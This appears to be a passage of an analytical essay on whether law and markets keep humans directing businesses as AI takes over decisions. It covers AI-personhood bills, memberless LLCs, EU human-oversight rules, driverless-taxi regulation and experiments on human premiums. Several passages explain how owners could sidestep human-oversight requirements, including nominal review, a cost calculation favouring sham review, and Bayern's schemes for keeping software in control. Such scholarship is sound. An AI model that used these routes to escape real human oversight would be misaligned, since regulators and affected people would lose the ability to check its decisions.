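A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court. Companies are legal persons, and several American states have considered laws to prevent AI from becoming one:

| State | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies AI legal personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood |
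| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026, not enacted by June | Would deny AI legal personhood |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | Would deny AI personhood and bar it from serving as an officer, director or manager |
| Missouri | Bill pending in June 2026 | Would do the same as Ohio's bill |

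*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) also counts a 2023 North Dakota law as a ban on AI personhood. But *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) points out that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person".

The laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee do little to stop owners from handing every decision to an AI. An owner who does this doesn't need the AI to be a legal person, because the company already is one. The company signs the leases and owns the stock that the AI chooses. The sponsors of Tennessee's law mention AI-powered robots that companies have appointed as chief executives (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). But the law only changes a definition, and an owner can still follow an AI's advice on everything.

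The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and void any appointment of an AI as a manager. An owner could get round this by keeping the title of manager and doing whatever the AI recommended. Another clause would be harder to get round. It requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI that could affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and almost any business decision affects someone's property. But the bill does not require a human to do the overseeing, so a court might accept automated controls.

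The Oklahoma House passed its bill 94 to 2, but the bill then stalled. Its sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on AI, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that he may try again with new versions of his ideas. The Regulatory Review criticizes the state laws and bills because none has an expiry date or a scientific review, so they would stay in force however much AI changes. That would make any protection for human direction durable, but these laws and bills don't protect it.

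### Companies without members

Delaware's rule about human directors applies to corporations, but many smaller American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners, called members, can run the company largely as they like under a private operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that an LLC could even have no members, leaving software in control.

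Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how a founder could put software in control of an LLC. The founder creates the LLC, becomes its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever the software decides, transfers the software and equipment to the LLC, and leaves. The LLC can still own property, make contracts and sue, but no human has a say in its decisions.

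In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not allow the last step. He relies partly on definitions such as New York's, which describes an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law lets an LLC survive for a time without members. That time is 180 days unless the operating agreement sets another period, according to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. A model law for other states dissolves a memberless LLC after 90 days, but apparently lets the operating agreement change this. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* still concludes that the law probably prohibits companies without human managers, though an LLC has a better chance of being allowed than a partnership.

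Bayern also offers two alternatives in case a court insists that an LLC have members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 scattered strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no. At most 980 would then vote yes, so the software would stay in control.

An owner who wants the profits has no reason to create a memberless company and can instead remain the only member while letting the software decide. Bayern considers this arrangement fragile because the member can rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's gains, but an owner would see both as advantages. Full delegation is therefore easier to arrange than a memberless company, and the argument between Bayern and Scherer hardly affects it. The main exception is large listed companies, since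 LLCs are mostly used outside public stock markets.

A memberless company could still affect competition, because it has no owner to pay. If two companies each earn 10% a year on their capital, and one pays out 4% to its owner while the other reinvests everything, the ownerless company grows four percentage points faster. An ownerless company may also avoid tax. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* imagines a tax-filing service whose owner no one can trace. The service escapes tax on its income, so it undercuts services with known owners. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because that is where it helps most to have no one who can be arrested.

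### Human oversight in European law

The European Union regulates particular decisions rather than who sits on the board. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants, evaluate employees or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires businesses that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

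These articles don't require a human to approve every decision. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. But an employer's overseer could watch a hiring system and step in only occasionally. Choosing products, setting ordinary prices and entering new markets are not on the high-risk list. An owner could therefore hand the whole strategy of a European retailer to AI and keep a few people to oversee recruitment.

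Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A business can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the business relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

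The word "solely" seems to allow nominal human control, since a lender could have an employee sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so having an employee at the lender sign the refusal does not change that.

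National courts have also examined what reviewers actually do. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's use of software to detect fraud and deactivate drivers' accounts. Uber said that its employees reviewed these decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. Such scrutiny makes nominal human control riskier, but it depends on someone bringing a case and obtaining evidence about the reviewers.

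### Whether reviewers change decisions

Human reviewers often change very few automated decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. In the United States, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

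A low rate of changes could also mean that the software was usually right, so it is more informative to look at what reviewers do when it is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. Unlike a clerk who sees only a score, they also had information from the calls and official records.

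Reviewers who do intervene can also make decisions worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that gave managers the results of a job test. Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with employees who left sooner. If a law required a firm like these to give its reviewers more freedom, the firm would lose money through worse hiring as well as have a higher wage bill.

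Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and pays reviewers €40 an hour. Spending five minutes on each decision would cost about €333,000 a year, and spending ten seconds would cost about €11,000, so the lender saves about €322,000 by making the review nominal. If the penalty for nominal review is €3 million, real review is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above about 11% a year. If the lender instead gets consent to automate and spends five minutes reviewing each of the 1% of decisions that people contest, the reviews cost about €3,300. This option is lawful, costs less than nominal review, and leaves 99% of decisions to AI.

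### Rules that owners can avoid or repeal

Where a law does require real human decisions, its effect on competition depends on who can avoid it. Company law is the easiest to avoid, because American states generally govern a company's internal management by the law of the state where it was formed. Bayern argues that software-run companies therefore need only one state to permit them. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states had already changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by computer code.

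LoPucki dislikes this result but agrees that it would be hard to prevent. States compete for the income from registering companies, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. An owner can also move a company's registration quickly while the shop, its customers and its staff stay where they are. LoPucki concludes that it is virtually impossible for any one government to regulate control by algorithms.

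The European rules are harder to escape because they also cover some foreign businesses. The GDPR applies to those that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and the AI Act applies to those that use an AI system's output there. A lender in Singapore can avoid both only by giving up European borrowers. Among lenders who serve Europeans, requiring real human review of a decision would therefore bring the growth gap from that decision close to zero. It would not make the gap negative, because human-directed lenders would have to pay for the same reviews.

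Owners outside Europe could still increase their capital faster. Suppose two regions start with equal capital. One requires human decisions throughout business, and its capital grows 3% a year. The other allows full delegation to AI, and its capital grows 6% a year. After 30 years the first region has about 30% of their combined capital, even though no human-directed owner there has lost ground to a local rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect such differences in growth to put pressure on countries that keep these rules.

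The EU has already postponed some of its human-review requirements. Lawmakers moved the start date of the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties now start in August 2028, a year later than planned. Delaware's requirement for human directors, by contrast, costs companies very little, so they have little reason to fight it. It could easily outlast the European rules while still allowing companies to leave nearly every decision to AI.

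## Driverless taxis: how rules and insurance came to accept the missing human

A legal requirement for a human can also disappear because the machine gets better at the job. California once allowed self-driving cars on public roads only with a person at the wheel who could take over. It dropped that requirement in 2018, and driverless taxis now give more than a million rides a month there. The state began by letting a few cars drive alone in a few places, and it kept the power to stop them. It did this without proof that the cars were safer than human drivers, which nobody could have supplied because driverless cars had not driven enough miles.

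### From a safety driver to paid rides

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. A company that wants to run a driverless taxi service also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which first requires an active DMV deployment permit, according to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*.

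Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, got the first permit to test without a driver in October 2018. Hawkins (2018) reported that Waymo would limit the cars to five towns around its headquarters, an area it knew well. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company wrote that nobody yet had a fully satisfactory way to compare such cars with human drivers, and the evidence came later, from the driving that the permits allowed.

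Permission has always been limited to particular areas, and the DMV can withdraw it. Until November 2025, Waymo could operate in southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV then approved a much larger area, but Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego. Another company, Pony.ai, lost its permit after one of its cars hit barriers in the road. The California State Assembly records that the DMV let Pony.ai return by late 2022, but only with a safety driver.

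Heavy trucks are now starting to go through the same process. California barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds until new DMV rules took effect in July 2026, and by August a company called Kodiak had a permit to test its trucks (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California*). The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have sued to overturn the rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*).

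### Cruise loses its permits

In August 2023 the CPUC gave Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), permission to expand its paid driverless service. Less than two months later, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the taxi braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. A human driver would probably have got out to look.

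Cruise met officials the next day and showed them video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the car's second movement from another government agency and received the full footage ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

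The DMV would therefore let Cruise drive again only with a human driver, but it was also punishing the company for hiding what happened. It is hard to know how long the suspension would have lasted if Cruise had shown the whole video. Federal regulators fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and the company agreed to pay another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report.

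Those fines were tiny compared with the cost of running Cruise, which had lost over $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition, so the accident was probably only part of the reason. Regulation made removing the driver very expensive for Cruise, but Waymo, which had also removed the driver, kept its permits throughout and could compete for much of the business Cruise left behind.

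### What the insurance claims showed

Insurance claims were one of the first ways to compare Waymo with human drivers. They are especially relevant to the growth gap because they measure harm that someone has asked the owner to pay for. A study by Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, found no injury claims in Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles and 0.78 property claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) objects that Swiss Re had to estimate how far its human customers drove, so the human rate may be inaccurate.

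Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles, over which Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives these as 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas, which implies about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's two injury claims may partly reflect luck, but its true rate would be unlikely to produce more than seven over that distance. Compared only with people driving recent car models, Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

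Suppose an average property claim costs $5,000 and an average injury claim $50,000. Insurers would then pay about 6.4 cents a mile for human drivers and about 0.6 cents for Waymo. Expected liability was once a reason to keep a driver, but removing the driver would now reduce it by nearly six cents a mile. A single very large claim could change that average, and most taxi companies would save much more on the driver's wage.

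### The crash data of 2026

The newest figures come from Waymo and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

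Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, using reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of total mileage in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

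The human drivers Waymo is compared with include drunk, tired and distracted ones. A taxi owner deciding whether to keep human drivers would want to know how Waymo compares with professionals, but Waymo says the public data are not good enough for that comparison. To match Waymo, professionals would have to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to test whether it causes fewer deaths than human drivers. The cities where it operates have little snow.

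Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made their own comparison by reading the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judging which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

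### A good record and a freeway ban

Waymo has grown quickly because of this record. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The article names Tesla, Motional and Amazon's Zoox as Waymo's rivals. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 Waymo rides in California in September, though the company's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

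The DMV nevertheless barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of its taxis had entered a closed construction zone south of San Francisco. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another taxi tried to pass police who were slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over similar problems and recalled almost 3,900 vehicles in June. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard".

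Waymo's crash figures exclude freeways, so they could not settle the dispute. A good average safety record would not have reassured people working on a closed road either. A person who drives into a construction zone might get a ticket, while everyone else keeps driving. But Waymo's taxis all run the same software, so the DMV had reason to restrict all of them.

The ban gives human drivers an advantage. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that it could make Waymo's trips longer and change their cost relative to Uber or Lyft, whose drivers can still take the freeway. But the advantage will end once Waymo convinces the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, and it continues to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

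### What people still do

Waymo's software drives, but it can request help from a remote worker when it cannot interpret a situation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, taxis stopped at junctions with dead traffic lights while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do, and traffic backed up across the city. Dead traffic lights confuse human drivers too, but they can decide what to do without waiting for the same remote staff.

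People also clean, charge and repair the cars. In 2025, Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious recent crashes. The one that was arguably most clearly the company's fault involved a wheel coming off, a mechanical failure that better driving software would not have prevented.

When a driverless car's software conflicts with what the authorities want, people decide what happens. Under the rules that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can order driverless cars to leave an area within two minutes, and companies must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) adds that remote operators will need licences and that the DMV can send companies notices for traffic violations. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher quoted there, thinks that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company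 but that a record of violations helps the DMV act on patterns. A company can challenge a suspension, as the DMV told Cruise, but must keep its cars off the road in the meantime.

Waymo's managers still choose which cities to enter and when to pull back, so Waymo is a human-directed firm that has automated one job. Its history is good evidence of how the law can come to accept a machine doing a task that once required a person, but weaker evidence that the law would accept a machine running a company.

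### Measuring an AI manager

Driving is unusually easy to judge. Every mile is another chance to crash, a crash is obvious at once, and the millions of people who drive the same streets provide a comparison. Serious mistakes in running a company are rarer and may take years to show.

Suppose 2% of comparable companies run by people collapse each year. If 100 companies run by AI all survived a year, that would prove little, because 100 run by people would all survive 13% of the time. With about 150 companies, that chance would fall to 5%. If AI halved the risk of collapse, a one-year trial would need more than 1,000 companies to have a good chance of showing it. Even then, if they all used the same model, their success might only mean that a shared fault had not appeared yet.

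Insurers' methods for learning from limited experience still need a lot of data. Jang calculates how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own crash rate and how much to the average across cities. In Austin, Waymo had 10.2 crashes per million miles, including very minor ones, compared with an average of 5.6. Even after 7.3 million miles, Jang's method gives Austin's own record a weight of only about 12%, which produces an estimate of 6.1. For Miami, where Jang used no local record, the plausible range was 0.05 to 11.3. An insurer with one year of accounts from an AI-run shop would have to rely almost entirely on what it knew about other shops.

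Each software update can also change the risk, so Jang's model treats Waymo's software versions separately. An insurer of a shop like Andon's, which kept changing AI models, would need to know which model made each decision and judge how far one model's record applies to the next.

Regulators would also need a count of AI-run businesses, including the ones that closed. Without it, they could not calculate a failure rate, just as IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for companies that kept their mileage private. They would need a record of which decisions people made, too, because an AI might otherwise get credit for results that depended on a clerk ignoring its worst orders. For a fair comparison, they would have to match each business with human-run ones of similar size and age in the same industry, much as Waymo matches neighbourhoods.

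Regulators would have to decide what counts as an accident when an AI runs a business. Bankruptcy is easy to count but mostly hurts owners and creditors. Price-fixing and unpaid refunds hurt customers, who may never find out, so insurance claims would miss much of the harm. Regulators would need to audit the AI's messages and transactions as well as collect complaints from the public.

At present, an owner generally needs no special permit to let AI manage a shop, so no equivalent of the DMV can demand such records or halt a bad manager. Insurers could fill part of that role by requiring full records and raising their limits as evidence accumulated. But an owner who could do without the insurance could ignore them, whereas Waymo needs a permit to put a driverless taxi on a Californian road.

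## Do buyers pay more for human direction? A market in computer games

Many taxi passengers in California evidently don't mind riding without a driver. Buyers of other things may care more about who made a product or decided what it should be like. Any human premium they pay narrows the growth gap, but a human-directed business comes out ahead only if the premium covers the cost of its people and makes up for whatever the AI does better. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured both the premium and the AI's advantage in a small market for computer games where people spent real money.

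### People and AI as game designers

In the first study, 296 Americans each designed three simple games. For each one, they started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three messages to an AI coding agent, testing the game before each message. The participants decided what to build, and the agent wrote all the code. This made them much like an owner who uses AI tools but still makes the decisions, except that they directed a single product rather than a business.

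For the competing games, another AI wrote one message to the same coding agent, asking it to redesign the same basic game. This AI couldn't play the result or ask for changes, so the people had an advantage.

The participants then acted as customers. Each saw up to four games from someone else's session and named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play each one for at least a minute instead of the basic game. A random draw set the price. Customers whose limit was above the price paid it and played the improved game, and the others played the basic one. Naming a false limit could only hurt them, because the limit affected whether they bought the game but not its price. The designer received a bonus equal to the customer's limit.

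Conlon and Schwardmann then had 180 people with creative jobs design games in the same way, and 549 new customers bid on a mixture of professional, amateur and AI games. In total, 1,025 people took part and the market contained more than 1,600 games.

### What the customers bid

Customers in the first study bid an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-directed ones. The AI's games were ahead at nearly every level of the market, including among the most popular games, so the human-directed games did not make up for their lower average with a few hits. The later customers also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative, although some theorists expect people to supply the new ideas when AI runs a business.

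The professionals' games got better ratings than the amateurs', but customers still bid roughly 5 cents less for them than for the AI's. Only 51 of the 180 professionals worked in the video-game industry, and the others were graphic designers and content creators. A team of experienced developers with several weeks might have beaten the AI, but the AI would probably also have improved if it could have tested its games.

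The AI may have done better partly because it put more ideas into each game. Its single message averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game over all three messages and amateurs wrote 60. Some participants watched the AI design a game before designing another of their own. Their later games were more fun and more creative, but still sold for less than the AI's.

Before they saw the AI's idea, most designers expected their own game to sell for more. Amateurs predicted that the AI's game would sell for 9 cents less than theirs, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the idea. An owner who overestimates their own taste might keep directing a business at a loss, but perhaps only until a competitor's product appears.

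Many participants also enjoyed the work. Amateurs were willing to pay an average of 36 cents to have their game on a public website, almost as much as customers would pay to play it. Some owners may likewise accept a lower profit because they like being in charge. They then bear the cost themselves, as their capital grows more slowly.

### The premium that people would have needed

Conlon and Schwardmann told randomly chosen customers whether each game came from a participant working with an AI or from an AI alone. If customers value human direction, the AI's lead should be smaller among those who were told. The last column below gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the paper's statistics.

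| | AI's lead, designer hidden | AI's lead, designer disclosed | Human premium | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 4.3 cents | −4 to 13 cents |
| All studies together | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 0.8 cents | −5 to 7 cents |

Neither premium is distinguishable from zero. If disclosure had no effect, a difference of 0.8 cents or more would arise by chance 79% of the time with all the studies combined (p = 0.79). Customers noticed the labels, since they later correctly recalled who had designed 93% of the games. Telling them that the human designer would receive their bid as a bonus made no difference either.

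The human-directed games needed a premium of 6.8 cents, or roughly a fifth of their price, to sell for as much as the AI's games. In the first study alone, they needed 11.8 cents, or about 30%. Even a premium of about 7 cents, the top of the range for all the studies, would only just cancel the AI's lead.

The premium must also cover the designer's time. If a person earning $20 an hour spends 15 minutes on a game, human direction costs $5 per game. With 100 buyers, that adds 5 cents per copy and raises the necessary premium from 6.8 to 11.8 cents. With 10,000 buyers, it adds only 0.05 cents per copy, and nearly all of the necessary premium comes from the difference in quality. Human direction is therefore much easier to afford for a product that sells in large numbers, if people direct it about as well as the AI would.

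In the first study, customers who knew who designed a game bid 3.4 cents less for human-directed games than customers who didn't, and 7.7 cents less for AI games. The drop for human-directed games may well be chance. But if the 4.3-cent difference between the two drops is a real premium for human direction, it arose because customers bid less for AI games rather than more for human-directed ones. The effect on selection would be the same either way, because selection depends on the difference between the two kinds of business.

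The experiment is limited because the prices were tiny, each game lasted about a minute, and the designers were strangers to their customers. Conlon and Schwardmann say their results may not apply to markets with famous creators, such as music and books, and that people might pay more if they knew the designer.

### What people say and what they pay

In surveys, people say they value human work highly. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people in Bangladesh, most of them students, and 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. The question allowed only yes or no and mentioned no prices, so the result doesn't show how much more they would pay.

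An experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, shows why such answers may not predict sales. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, and gave it to 654 people. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew an AI had. The story broke off in the middle, and readers then bid part of a 50-cent bonus and offered up to six minutes of typing work to read the end.

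Readers who knew that an AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit. But the two groups' average bids, about 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents, and the typing time they offered differed by about two seconds. Readers who rated the story higher generally bid more, so the lower ratings should have reduced bids by about 1.3 cents.

Abel and Johnson also asked readers whether they would have bid differently if the story had been written by a human instead of an AI, or the reverse. More than a third said they would pay more for human writing, but even in this group the AI label made no significant difference to bids. But these readers had already read half the story, and may have bid just to find out how it ended. The label might have mattered more when they were deciding whether to start reading.

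Physical goods that people keep or display might be different. In 2025, Lane, Pickard and Walker published a laboratory experiment with "consumer indifference between human and AI production" in its title. Their follow-up with Timo Heinrich, *A Silver Lining?* (Hamburg University of Technology, 2026), covers two kinds of product. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), a plan for auctions of art prints and of mugs with haiku on them, predicts that buyers will bid less when they know that an AI made the picture or the poem. Bidders compete in groups of four with £12 each, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The planned sample of about 1,000 people is large enough to detect a difference of roughly 60 pence, but might miss a smaller one.

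*The Creativity of AI* describes another set of auctions, in which people bid on drawings by human artists and on AI drawings based on them. The AI's landscapes attracted higher bids. As with the games, buyers liked the human work less, so any premium for human artists would have had to make up for that.

Music provides some evidence for a premium. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) report in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI* that listeners preferred AI-generated songs when they did not know the source. Listeners who knew that a song was AI-generated were less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it. The effect came mainly from pop listeners, while fans of electronic dance music cared less. Perhaps pop fans are more attached to the singer. If so, the premium may depend on the audience knowing the performer, and the game designers were anonymous.

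### What sells in online marketplaces

Sales figures record real purchases but rarely the reasons for them. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports on CGTrader, an online marketplace for the 3D models that architects and game designers use. Between June 2025 and May 2026, about one in six new models was AI-generated, but AI-generated models earned only one in every 90 dollars spent on the site. They made up 2.6% of purchases, so their average price was about 42% of that of other models.

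CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, thinks buyers simply want better models. In the company's data, 20% of customers had tried an AI-generated model and found it inadequate, while 5% had found it worked well. Buyers who had been disappointed would avoid AI-generated models even if they had no preference for human work. The designers who uploaded AI-generated models had presumably chosen what to generate, in which case people directed both kinds of product.

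The preference may be temporary. The source of these figures, CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), adds that AI's share of purchases rose from about 1% to 3.5% during the year, mainly because of price. CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026) describes a significant drop in sales at CGTrader and its competitor TurboSquid. Sales may have fallen because buyers now generate simple models themselves, which would not show up in AI's share of marketplace purchases.

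Results differ in other markets. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that sales on a popular image platform rose after it admitted AI art, while human creators fared worse. For books, Reimers and Waldfogel, in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that more than half of the titles released in 2025 contained AI text and that readers used these books less. But most of the difference came from which authors chose to use AI, and the gap is shrinking. Human authors will lose any advantage in quality if AI catches up, but they might keep one that comes from readers wanting a human author.

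### Human work under an AI manager

A premium for human work would not necessarily keep humans in charge of business decisions. At the Stockholm café, people made the coffee and an AI ran the business. A fully automated record company could sign human singers, and an AI-run gallery could sell paintings by human artists. If customers pay extra for a human singer or painter, the AI will hire one, and the owner will collect the premium without making any decisions.

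The difference between human labour and human direction matters most in the markets where buyers are most likely to pay a premium. In art, people often want to know that someone meant something by the work. The title of *Beauty Is Human* (2026) states that when people love AI-generated art, "they think a human made it". A painter or novelist who works alone provides both the labour and the direction, but in a film studio or a fashion house, an AI could choose the projects and set the budgets while human artists do the visible work.

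For status goods, the price is part of the attraction. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* cites the economist Thorstein Veblen, who in 1899 compared a hand-made silver spoon with a machine-made copy. He argued that even if nobody could tell them apart by looking, people would value the hand-made spoon more once they knew which it was, partly because expensive things display wealth. This premium could survive better AI, because making copies cheaper does not make human labour plentiful. An online experiment with private bids would probably not detect the premium, because nobody else sees what the bidder bought. But Veblen's buyers were paying for the silversmith's hours of work, which they would still get if an AI managed the workshop.

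Care is another likely case, because the patient or client may want another person's attention as well as a good result. *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* cites an experiment in which people who received consoling emails reacted badly to senders who had used AI. A nursing home could meet this wish for human attention with human nurses who work under an AI manager. Families might also want a human manager they can complain to, but a receptionist without much power might satisfy that separate wish.

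Some buyers may object to any use of AI, which would also hurt human-directed businesses that use it. Experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people marked down art with an AI label even when the AI had only helped a human artist. An owner who makes every important decision but uses AI for drawing or coding might therefore get no premium. Avoiding AI altogether would earn the premium but give up the savings from using it.

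One earlier study came closer to testing whether it matters who decides. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) describes four ways of producing text for ten products and campaigns: people wrote alone, ChatGPT wrote alone, people could edit ChatGPT's drafts, or ChatGPT edited people's drafts and had the final say. MIT Sloan reports that participants who knew the source favoured human content but showed no aversion to AI content. However, having the final say over an advertisement involves much less control than running the company that pays for it.

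### Labels and proof

Buyers can pay more for human direction only if they can find out which products have it. In the game experiment, customers who did not know the designer guessed that AI games had a 59% chance of being human-designed and that human-directed games had a 58% chance. They could not tell the difference from the games themselves, so any premium would have depended entirely on the label.

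According to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*, clothing, cookware, baby and beauty brands now promote their content as human-made. Some online retailers instead require a label on AI-generated books, as Abel and Johnson note, but a seller who expects the label to reduce sales has a reason to leave it off.

False labels can drive out honest sellers. Suppose customers would pay $11 for a product they knew a person had directed and $10 for one they knew an AI had directed. Human direction costs the seller 60 cents per item. If every label is true, the human-directed firm earns 40 cents more per item than a firm that delegates to AI. But if half of the labelled products really come from AI, customers who know this will pay only $10.50, and the honest firm earns 10 cents less per item than a firm that delegates and uses no label. The honest firm would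 then earn more if it delegated too, which would make the label even less reliable. A trustworthy check that cost 30 cents per item would restore the $11 price but leave the honest firm with an advantage of only 10 cents.

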